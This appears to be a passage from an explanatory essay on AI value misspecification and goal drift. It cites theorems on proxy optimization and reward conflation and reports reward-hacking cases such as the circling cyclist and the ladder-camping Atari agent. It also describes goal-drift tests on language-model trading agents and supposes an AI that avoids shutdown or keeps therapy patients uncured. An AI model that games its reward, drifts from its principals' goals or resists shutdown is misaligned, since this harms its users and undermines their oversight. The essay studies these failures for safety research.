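More questions would only have made the AI surer. After 100 answers in the same proportion, its odds on harvest would be about ten trillion to one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where beliefs go when the true explanation may be missing. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate his result for a finite list of candidates: the belief converges to whichever candidate is closest to the truth. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

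D(p* ‖ p_θ) = Σ_x p*(x) · log( p*(x) / p_θ(x) )

Here p*(x) is the actual probability of answer x, and p_θ(x) is its probability according to candidate θ. With natural logarithms, the owner's answers are 0.10 away from the harvest theory and 0.38 away from the wildlife theory. Each answer adds the difference, 0.28, to the log odds on harvest on average. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, found that probability also concentrates on the nearest candidates when the list is infinite.

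If she said yes exactly half the time, both theories would be equally far from the truth. The AI's odds would then wander up and down forever, as in Berk's example of a belief that never settles. If the AI kept asking, its odds would be certain to cross the threshold for clearing the scrub eventually.

The true value may normally be missing from the candidates an agent considers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so it can't hold an exact model of that world. Even then, if the agent gave a candidate a starting probability of π, its predictions will never do worse than that candidate's by more than log(1/π) in total, measured by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. The land AI will therefore predict the owner's answers almost as well as the harvest theory does. But this guarantee applies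 only to predictions, not to actions, and the harvest theory doesn't cover the villa.

Slower learning sometimes helps. Bervoets and colleagues study an agent that moves only part of the way to the belief given by Bayes' rule, and a smaller part each time (1/n after n observations, for example). They prove that its predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its candidates. The land AI would settle at two thirds harvest and one third wildlife, which predicts a yes exactly 60% of the time. With that mixture, clearing the scrub scores about −27, so the villa survives. This is partly luck, since wildlife is a reason against clearing. If both values on the list had favoured ploughing, no mixture of them would have protected the villa.

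### When behaviour fits every value

Adding the villa to the list may not be enough either. If the owner leaves her lower field unploughed every year, she may be protecting something under it, or she may want a crop and keep putting off the work.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only her policy, π, and any pair with p(R) = π fits it. Such a pair exists for every R, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. So her behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

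Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does (1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other) | Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that this makes things no better:

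1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute her behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few lines of code turn a description of her behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. They are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more. It must record how strongly each bias affects her, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
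4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the sensible reward function and its planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

They call the third step a conjecture and argue for it from psychology and from the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The fourth step doesn't depend on the third.

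Watching her for longer won't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer can predict her perfectly. Talking to her won't help either, because what she says is also behaviour.

One could object that program length depends on the programming language, and that in a contrived language the correct pair could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that any reasonable language can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly. A more serious objection is that people judge one another's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a sensible want or a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

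Even modest assumptions can narrow the possibilities considerably. If the AI assumes that the owner is usually better than chance at getting what she wants, it can reject the pair with the minus signs. If it also assumes that her regrets are evidence of mistakes, it can tell procrastination from protection by whether she later complains about the unploughed field.

Stronger assumptions let an AI infer more about what people value, but they can be wrong. Many methods assume that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. An owner who puts off ploughing every year would then seem to like the field unploughed. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a middle ground between such assumptions and relying on simplicity alone, such as starting from random errors and adjusting towards the person's actual habits. They also warn that a wrong model of people can lead to disastrous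 decisions made with high confidence. A wrong model would also make the AI discount the owner's attempts to stop it, as any wrong learning rule can.

### Leaving something out of the score

An AI that averages over harvest and wildlife is still maximizing a single score, and the villa is nowhere in it. Results about incomplete scores therefore apply to it, however unsure it is between the values it does consider. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the best-known of these results under the following conditions:

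- A person cares about L features of the world. Her utility is continuous and rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with each feature.
- The robot's proxy is continuous, covers fewer than L features and rises with each one it covers.
- The robot pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

If the robot settles on a final state, every feature left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to an omitted feature could go to one the proxy includes.

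This needn't be a disaster, because the gains might make up for the loss. The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which they can't. Suppose that for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Then, for any such proxy and any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up at or below that level if an omitted feature can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set for some level isn't closed and bounded, the guarantee of harm fails for some proxy.

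Suppose the owner has 30 units of money to divide between harvest, wildlife and the villa, and each doubling of any share is worth 1 to her. An even split gives each of them 10. An AI that ignores the villa will move the villa's money to the other two, raising each to at most 15. Those increases gain her at most 1.17, but every halving of the villa's share loses her 1. The first halving leaves her 0.36 worse off overall, and her net loss grows without limit as the villa's share approaches zero. If the law required at least 5 units for the villa, she would lose at most 0.36. If each unit of money were worth the same to her wherever it went, she would lose nothing.

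Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but measure only the first two. In their simulation, overall utility rises at first and then falls as the system takes resources from the two unmeasured goals, so early success is poor evidence that a proxy is safe.

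### Proxies that leave nothing out

Many everyday proxies are too crude rather than incomplete. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, mentions test scores as a proxy for education and citation counts as a proxy for good research. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, follow his suggestion to study proxies that cover every feature but weigh them differently than people do.

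They consider the states in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. If the set of possible states is bounded and people value at least one of these states at η or less, then optimizing some proxy that rises with every feature will produce an outcome that people value at η or less. For example, a restaurant AI might care about both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it gave too much weight to the number of meals, it would buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, sacrificing satisfaction entirely.

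In another of their examples, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An AI can agree with people about the other three and still rate the crash highest. They also show that in a continuous world, if designers allow a proxy any error in matching human values, however small, some dangerous proxy will meet the designers' requirement, because it can rate the worst state highly over a range so narrow that almost any test can miss it.

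Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a spike is unnatural. They prove that dangerous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. A system that learns simple functions more readily than complicated ones might rarely produce a spike, but this tendency would not rule out the restaurant's bad exchange rate, which is simple.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) is closer to how designers choose proxies in practice. It calls a proxy good if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary *base policy*, and says a system exploits the proxy if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In its traffic example, average speed goes up as commuting times go down when people drive as they usually do. But a system trained to maximize average speed earned less true reward than typical human driving. The correlation applied only to the situations that ordinary driving leads to.

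How much would a designer have to tell an AI to make its score safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower limit on the number of bits:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [ V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ]

V is the lowest average result that counts as safe. Roughly, v is what a very capable AI would achieve by maximizing a random score, and p is the chance that it could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small photo file. Marklund and colleagues expect the real numbers to be far more extreme. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices are impossible.

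The proof assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome tells the AI nothing about the worth of another. A second version lets similar outcomes be grouped so that each group shares the same worth, and the paper argues that the number of bits would still be very large. But the AI still can't learn anything about one group from another, whereas someone who hears that the owner treasures her villa can guess that she'd also want to keep an old chapel.

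*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) is an attempt to make such guesses precise. It analyzes how many proxies a learner must see before it does well on others from the same family. The answer depends on an assumption about how the proxies the learner has seen relate to the rest, and someone still has to supply that assumption.

### When the concepts change

An AI can lose even a value on its list if it changes how it describes the world. Suppose its first map shows the villa as a single dot marked "site", and its goal is to preserve the site. Later it builds a better model made up of individual stones, layers of soil and their positions, with nothing called "site". The AI could take "site" to mean the stones, in which case it can move them to a shed and plough the field, or their arrangement in the soil, in which case it has to leave them alone. It can't use the old map to decide which reading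 is right, because the dot represented both the stones and their arrangement.

Demski and Garrabrant call this an *ontological crisis*, following a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc. The AI could look for the part of its new model that behaves most like the old dot, but both the stones and their arrangement stayed where the dot was.

People's values often survive such changes. For example, people still care about their furniture after learning that it is made of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because people's values refer to everyday things, not to physics, so a new theory of physics leaves them intact. An AI's values might also survive if it kept its everyday concepts alongside its more detailed ones, though nobody has a good general account of how the two levels should fit together.

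The AI's concepts may also never have matched the owner's. John Wentworth, who called this the pointers problem in 2020, argued that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, many of which they can't observe directly. For example, the owner may want to honour her father's wishes. An AI could predict everything she does from her habits without having any concept of those wishes. Good predictions therefore don't prove that the AI has the right concepts. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent can predict well while being badly wrong about hidden causes if the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers.

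### Leaving room for "something else"

One remedy is to keep some probability for "none of the above". Suppose the land AI gives 1% to an unknown value under which the owner might say yes at any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, and splits the remaining 99% between harvest and wildlife as before. After the first ten answers, the unknown value still has 1.1% and wildlife has 0.7%. If the AI assumes that clearing would be as bad under the unknown value as under wildlife, and that asking would be as useful, the combined 1.8% is enough to make it ask the owner directly what she cares about. After 100 answers, 60 of them yes, it is 98% sure that neither harvest nor wildlife is right.

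Reserving some probability for an unknown value does little harm when the list is complete. If the owner values harvest and says yes 80 times out of 100, that probability drops to about 0.1% and the AI continues its work. But the AI has to guess how bad its actions might be under a value it can't describe. It also notices that the list is incomplete only if her answers look odd. If she answers every question as a farmer would, and the villa matters only once a plough reaches it, the reserved probability will shrink when the AI needs it most.

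Designers can also correct the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, regular changes to the proxy can make the person better off even if the robot otherwise behaves as badly as the proxy permits. But she has to notice the damage between changes. She can do that when a website slowly loses diversity, but not when a plough can destroy the villa in an afternoon.

### Trying less hard

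Since the theorems blame extreme optimization, another remedy is to limit it. Cross and colleagues recommend *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution b over possible actions, such as the plans that ordinary land managers would make. It ranks the plans by its own estimate of their worth, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random:

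Q(a) = b(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. So for any harm c(a) ≥ 0, whether or not anyone has thought of it:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_b[c] / q

If one ordinary plan in 1,000 would destroy a buried villa, then with q = 0.1 the AI's plan has at most a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, even if the AI doesn't know that villas exist.

How much a quantilizer gives up by not always choosing the best plan depends on how much better the best plans are. If ordinary plans score anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability, an average one scores 5, and a quantilizer with q set to 0.1 averages 9.5. Lowering q to 0.01 raises this only to 9.95 and makes the permitted risk ten times larger. But a brilliant plan that one manager in a million would think of has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being chosen when q is 0.1, so a quantilizer would be poor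 at inventing things. The risk also adds up, and over 100 separate plans the limit allows one destroyed villa on average.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a related result called Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximizes its proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. If some of those policies would turn out better than others, then some proxy with arbitrarily little information beats them on average when optimized at a suitable strength. The law doesn't specify how to find that strength. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early.

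### Assuming the worst and asking for help

Much like the Lavaland robot, a pessimistic agent judges each plan by its worst result under any theory it takes seriously. Suppose the land AI has its original odds of 144 to 1, with no reserve for the unknown. If it considers only enough theories to cover 99% of its probability, it considers harvest alone and clears the scrub. To cover 99.9%, it must also consider wildlife. The worst result is then −100 for clearing, 0 for restoring the habitat, 4 for the mixed planting and 7 for asking, so it asks.

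Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter analysed a more general agent of this kind in 2020. It can hand a decision to a mentor, such as an experienced human, when its own prospects look poor. They proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before, even if its designers didn't name them. Over time, it also performs at least about as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less.

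That guarantee holds only if the agent's set of possible worlds includes the true one, so it protects against dangers the designers forgot to forbid, but not against dangers that all the agent's theories leave out. A wider set is less likely to leave out a danger, but it also makes the agent more cautious, since almost any change to the land would be terrible under some value. The mentor keeps such an agent from doing nothing, but the agent may never do much better than the mentor would have alone.

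## How do means turn into ends?

An AI can start with a good description of what its owner wants and still end up working for something else. Suppose the AI that manages land knows its owner wants a harvest, and it mends the fence every week because deer eat the crops. If the deer die out and it keeps mending the fence, using money the crops need, it is treating a means as an end. This is one form of drift, which is any process by which subgoals come to serve something other than the true value. The owner's wishes haven't changed, and the AI may still describe them correctly when she asks.

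### How a subgoal can take over

Yudkowsky imagines someone asking an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To get enough computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the proof. Computing power is a convergent subgoal, meaning that it is useful for almost any goal, but here the AI's pursuit of it defeats the purpose of the project.

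This could happen because the AI doesn't look far enough ahead. It might plan only as far as getting the computers, without considering what happens to the people. Checking every consequence of every plan would take too long, so Yudkowsky suggests using a rough measure, such as how many grams of matter a plan would affect, to decide which plans need a thorough check. That would flag a plan to dismantle the solar system, but not a plan to plough the scrub that covers the villa, because ploughing there moves no more soil than ploughing anywhere else.

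Programmers can also turn a subgoal into a top-level goal themselves. They may want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself instead of helping the few people around it, so they make self-improvement a separate goal and rank it above Friendliness. But they want the AI to improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could help more people later. Yudkowsky advises them to work out this reason and give it to the AI. The AI will then still spend most of its time on self-improvement, but it will stop if that no longer helps anyone.

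A subgoal can persist after it stops being useful if a change in a higher goal takes time to reach it. Yudkowsky considers an extreme case, an AI whose only goal can be achieved permanently. After that, every action should have no value to the AI. But if it has failed to update one old subgoal, only that subgoal still has value, and the AI may pursue it indefinitely.

The last cause is habit. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer asks an AI for the time over eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. The AI learns to begin its answer with "six", so when he asks at 7:13, it tells him it is 6:13. Yudkowsky chose an error that no human would make because he thought people imagined AI habits too much like their own.

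### Why he wasn't worried

Yudkowsky didn't think these errors were a serious danger to a well-designed AI. In the design he recommended, the goal system contains only decisions, beliefs and final goals. A subgoal is just a belief that one thing leads to another. If an AI with this design mends a fence a thousand times, it gains good evidence about what mending does, but it doesn't come to value fences more.

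People often asked him whether an AI that was curious for the sake of Friendliness might come to find curiosity more interesting and drop Friendliness. He replied that they were picturing a human mind, in which pleasure can strengthen whatever thoughts accompany it. In his design, curiosity has no independent strength that pleasure could increase.

He accepted that an AI would need shortcuts and that some could become bad habits. But an AI that can foresee the harm has a reason to prevent it, and he lists several ways to do so:

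- It can record why it adopted each shortcut. If the reason no longer holds, it can find the shortcut and delete it.
- It can mark certain actions in advance as too risky to do without thinking.
- It can predict its own habits and avoid forming them where it will need to be flexible.
- It can quickly recheck actions that a person would perform by reflex.

With the first remedy, the AI would store "begin with six" together with the fact that the programmer always asks between six and seven. At 7:13 that fact is no longer true, so the AI would drop the shortcut. The land AI would likewise store "mend the fence" with the reason "because deer eat the crops".

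Yudkowsky also expected harmless mistakes of this kind to appear in the laboratory long before a catastrophic one, and to become rarer as the AI became more intelligent. He made an exception for habits in how an AI edits its own goals. These could lead to a catastrophe, so he wanted the AI to deliberate over every such decision.

These replies assume that one central process evaluates every action by tracing its consequences to the final goal, and can find and remove any shortcut that no longer leads there. Yudkowsky was describing a system that someone would design to work this way. He contrasted it with neural networks, in which he thought positive feedback could wipe out whole systems of thought. Nearly all of today's AI systems are neural networks.

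### What a trained system stores

Even a system that plans ahead needs stored judgements. Yudkowsky points out that the chess program Deep Blue searched through a vast number of moves but couldn't follow every position to a win or a loss, so it also counted pieces. Pieces matter in chess only as a means to winning. Search can correct a stored judgement if the error shows up within the moves the program examines, but beyond those moves the program has only the judgement to go on.

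In reinforcement learning, many agents learn such judgements from experience. The agent keeps a number V(s) for each state s, which estimates the total reward still to come. Whenever it moves from s to another state s′ and receives a reward r, it adjusts the number:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the gap between what the agent now expects and what it expected before. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes, and γ discounts later rewards.

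Suppose the land AI sharpens its plough, ploughs the field and brings in a harvest worth 10. After many seasons it has stored a value of 10 for a sharp plough and 10 for a ploughed field (with γ at 1). Then the owner loses interest in harvests, so the reward at the end falls to 0. If α is 0.5, the stored values change like this:

| Seasons since the change | Sharp plough | Ploughed field |
|---|---|---|
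| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 |

After a season of useless work, the AI values a sharp plough as much as ever. An AI that calculated its subgoals from its final goal would have put the plough away on the first day. The AI in the table can only learn that sharpening the plough is pointless by continuing to do it, and if its designers switched learning off at the end of training, both numbers will stay at 10. Recording reasons wouldn't be easy here either, because the AI has stored the number 10 without the reason for it, and in a large network even the number depends on millions of connections that are also used for other things.

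Training can also produce parts of a network that pursue goals of their own. It changes the network in whatever way raises its score, and nobody specifies how to earn that score. If intact fences always went with good harvests during training, a part that aims at intact fences may score as well as one that aims at harvests. The designers can't tell the two apart by score until intact fences no longer help the harvest, for example because the deer are gone.

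Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a case much like this in 2022, in early experiments on goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent to open chests in a game where each chest needed a key and keys were scarce. When they tested it in a version with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use, having had no reason in training to stop once it had enough.

Some people think that human values grow in a similar way. They suggest that a child starts with a few simple values and finds strategies for serving them. Later strategies depend on the early ones, which become too hard to replace and turn into values themselves. Proponents compare these early strategies to very old genes, such as those that plants use to make chlorophyll. So many other genes now work with these that replacing them would break too much, even though evolution does not specially favor them.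 An AI might find it just as hard to give up the fence if its routines for buying, hiring and planting all depended on it.

If this is right, the difference between means and ends depends partly on how hard something is to remove. But plenty of people do a job for the money for thirty years and never grow to love it, and people love some things the first time they try them. We can also still tell means from ends, because people drop a means once it no longer leads to its end, as with the car keys and the chocolate. So strategies may sometimes become values, but explaining how this happens gives no reason to want it in a machine.

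### Rewarding the agent for being nearly there

Drift can begin even earlier, in the reward that designers use for training. Marklund and colleagues, whose Alice ate vegetables for her health, study what happens when that reward mixes up the true reward of a state, r(s), with its value, V*(s), which also counts what the best policy would gain later. (They measure those later gains against r*, the best average reward per step that any policy can achieve.) A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, for some positive number c and some constant k:

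c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

The numbers c and k only change the scale. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the proxy treats a state's value as its reward, so it scores every means by what that means leads to.

One might expect this to do little harm. An agent that earns rewards for useful steps should take useful steps, and it may even learn faster. Marklund and colleagues show that it can do as badly as possible, using an example with three states:

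- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- In the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- In the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy is always to move on, which gives an average reward of r* = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1 per step.

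Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The last column shows a proxy that is 97% reward and 3% value, with values measured from the common state:

| State | Reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

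The terminal goal comes one step after the instrumental goal, so the two have nearly the same value. Even 3% of the instrumental goal's value is therefore enough to raise its score from −1 to 1.9. By the proxy, an agent that keeps doing full rounds earns about 1.0 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1.9. So the agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, and the person gets −1 per step.

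With these numbers, anything above about 2% is enough. At best, the agent can spend just under 1% of its time at the terminal goal, but it can spend all its time at the instrumental goal. A small error in valuing the instrumental goal therefore outweighs a huge reward that the agent can seldom collect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent gets the worst possible result in this example if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

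The theorem covers only this one example. The researchers expect the same problem in any environment that has both high-reward states the agent can't visit often and high-value, low-reward states it can visit as often as it likes. Farming has both, since the harvest comes once a year but an AI can sharpen a plough every day.

### How people's choices teach the wrong lesson

Designers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which they prefer. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. It takes the probability that someone prefers clip h to clip h′ to be:

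σ( Σ_h r − Σ_h′ r ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

But people also care about where a clip ends. Someone who picks a car thinks about how well it will age. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, a person adds the value of the final state to the rewards along the way:

σ( Σ_h r + V*(end of h) − Σ_h′ r − V*(end of h′) )

Suppose the clips are one step long and both start in the common state. In the first, the agent reaches the instrumental goal, and in the second it stays where it was. A person who judges by value will almost always prefer the first clip, since its final state has a value 97.1 higher. The learning method has no term for value, so it can fit this preference only by giving the instrumental goal a high reward.

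Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals each state's value plus a constant, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. In the three-state example, an agent that maximizes the learned reward again ends up at −1 per step, and M no longer needs to be large. With ε at 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can do as much damage in this example.

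Their model unrealistically assumes that people know the true value of every state. A real owner may prefer a clip of a freshly sharpened plough because she wrongly believes that a sharp plough makes the harvest much bigger. Her mistake about a means to a good harvest would then lead the AI to want sharp ploughs for their own sake.

### Ladders, therapists and bicycles

Marklund and colleagues find a real case in Borja Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 experiments with learned rewards in Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. Getting the key completes the level and ends the game, so the agent can earn nothing more. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

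One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, patients put off a compulsion such as washing their hands, first for about a minute and then for longer and longer. If the AI learned its reward from people's choices between transcripts of sessions by human therapists, it would probably earn some reward whenever a patient held out for a minute. Because a cured patient stops coming, an AI that maximized this reward might keep its patients at one minute for years. The provider could correct this fault after noticing it, but the AI might then settle on some other halfway point.

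Conflation could give an AI a new reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose a person wants the AI to shut down, and it gets a small reward for each step towards doing so. It may then stay on to keep taking those steps. The usual worry is that an AI would protect itself because it needs to survive to reach other goals, but this AI would have been taught that shutdown is the goal.

Designers who write rewards by hand make the same mistake. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles. A boat in a racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling back to the same targets and never finished the lap.

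In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add hand-written bonuses that help an agent learn faster without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as how close a simulated cyclist is to its destination, and pays a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The cyclist gains by riding closer and loses by riding away, so with γ at 1 a full circle earns no net bonus. This works because the designer knows which part of the reward is the bonus, whereas a reward learned from people's choices already has the two parts mixed together.

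Another possibility is to score each action by its *advantage*, which is how much worse it is than the best action available. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent can't gain by waiting at an instrumental goal. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1.97 and moving on has an advantage of 0. According to Marklund and colleagues, Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024) showed that an exact advantage function preserves the best policies, but also found that agents did poorly when the learned function was only approximate.

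Marklund and colleagues think future systems might separate what people's choices reveal about ends from what those choices reveal about means. But they doubt that anyone can do this perfectly, and their example shows that confusing the two even slightly can cause trouble. They leave finding a remedy to later work, though they would prefer a general method to a series of patches.

### Testing language models for drift

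Researchers can measure drift directly in language-model agents. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each model's text, gave the model its goal. The model then traded shares over a series of simulated quarters, choosing between shares that suited the goal of maximizing profit and shares that suited the goal of minimizing carbon emissions.

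The researchers compared each test run with a run in which nothing distracted the model. If the model put 80% of its budget into the right shares without distractions and 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

In one test, the models read news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but nobody explicitly told them to change their goal. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the system prompt simply told them to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it told them to minimize emissions. A stronger prompt, which called this their "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every model.

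In a second test, closer to the question of means and ends, the final goal was to reduce emissions, but the prompt told the model to pursue profit first, until the fund had met a target such as a certain size. The model then had to detect that it had reached the target, sell its high-emission shares and work on reducing emissions for ten quarters. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its purchases didn't drift in any of 240 runs.

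The models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. Almost all the shares Claude 3.5 Haiku bought after the switch were the right ones, but the longer it had pursued the subgoal of profit, the more of its old shares it kept.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions explains little of it. Then they kept the messages to the model but replaced its past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, most of all in the models that had drifted most before. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

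If the explanation is right, much of this drift is habit, since a model that copies random strings hasn't come to value them. But the models' descriptions of their goals changed too. When the test combined a profit phase with pressure to pursue profit, GPT-4o mini named a goal at odds with its instructions in a large majority of runs. The model may have copied that answer from the pattern of the text, so the result doesn't settle whether it had adopted profit as an end.

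### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading tests with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without "thinking" (reasoning at length before acting). The score is roughly the fraction of the fund in the wrong shares at each step, so a model that corrects itself can bring its score back to zero. In some tests, GPT-4o mini started the task and drifted, and then the newer model took over and could read everything GPT-4o mini had done.

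| Test | Result for the newer models |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure to abandon profit | Almost no drift in any of them |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after those 30 steps | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal |
| A temporary goal for 32 steps, then the final goal | Mostly low drift by the end, but more in Qwen3 and both versions of Claude |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after a similar switch | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps |
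| A new system prompt with the opposite goal after 15 steps | Qwen3 and Claude without thinking kept the old goal; the others switched |

The newer models seemed almost immune to drift until they read a transcript of another model drifting. When models took over after a change of goal, most recognized the right goal and invested each new budget accordingly, but they didn't sell the shares they had inherited. This casts doubt on the premise that a central process evaluates everything by the final goal, because whatever allowed these models to name the goal didn't control all their actions.

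In tests by Menon and colleagues, a model's obedience to its system prompt was a poor guide to how much it drifted. They added a user message that contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 came next, although it had drifted badly in other tests, while Gemini had drifted less but mostly followed the user.

Another test put the models in charge of an emergency-room queue, with instructions to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages from the administration urged the models to consider how ill patients were. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had faced this pressure, only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that the models recovered more easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

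In this test, though, "drift" means treating the sickest patients first, which many people would want. The score counts every departure from the instructions as a failure, even one that serves the true value better. The trading tests have a milder version of this problem. An email from a pension trustee is some evidence of what the fund's clients want, and an agent that treats its instructions as a guess about the true value should give the email some weight. A model that scores zero has followed its instructions, but it may have ignored evidence that they were wrong.

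The tests with a temporary goal and no outside pressure avoid this difficulty, because the model learns nothing new about what anyone wants and the instructions specify when to switch goals. Drift in those tests is clearly a failure to drop a means that has served its purpose. But the models had only two goals to choose between, both from a prompt, so the results don't show how firmly a model holds goals it acquired in training.

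### Passing on a subgoal without the reason for it

When one agent delegates work to another, it usually hands over a subgoal, which the recipient may treat as a final goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who makes proving the Riemann hypothesis an AI's top goal, and calls this a "lossy transmission". The programmer wants somebody to be alive to read the proof and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it, but the AI receives the goal without these related concerns.

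A subagent also loses the chance to notice that its instructions are wrong. Suppose the land AI is 99.5% sure that its owner values the harvest. That is above the 99.1% at which it stops asking, so it tells a contractor to clear the scrub. The contractor finds nesting boxes there, which are ten times as likely if the owner values wildlife rather than the harvest. If the land AI knew about the boxes, its confidence would fall to about 95%. Clearing the scrub would then be worth 4.7 and asking the owner 8.9, so it should stop and ask. But the contractor knows only that its job is to clear the scrub, so it treats the boxes as something else to remove.

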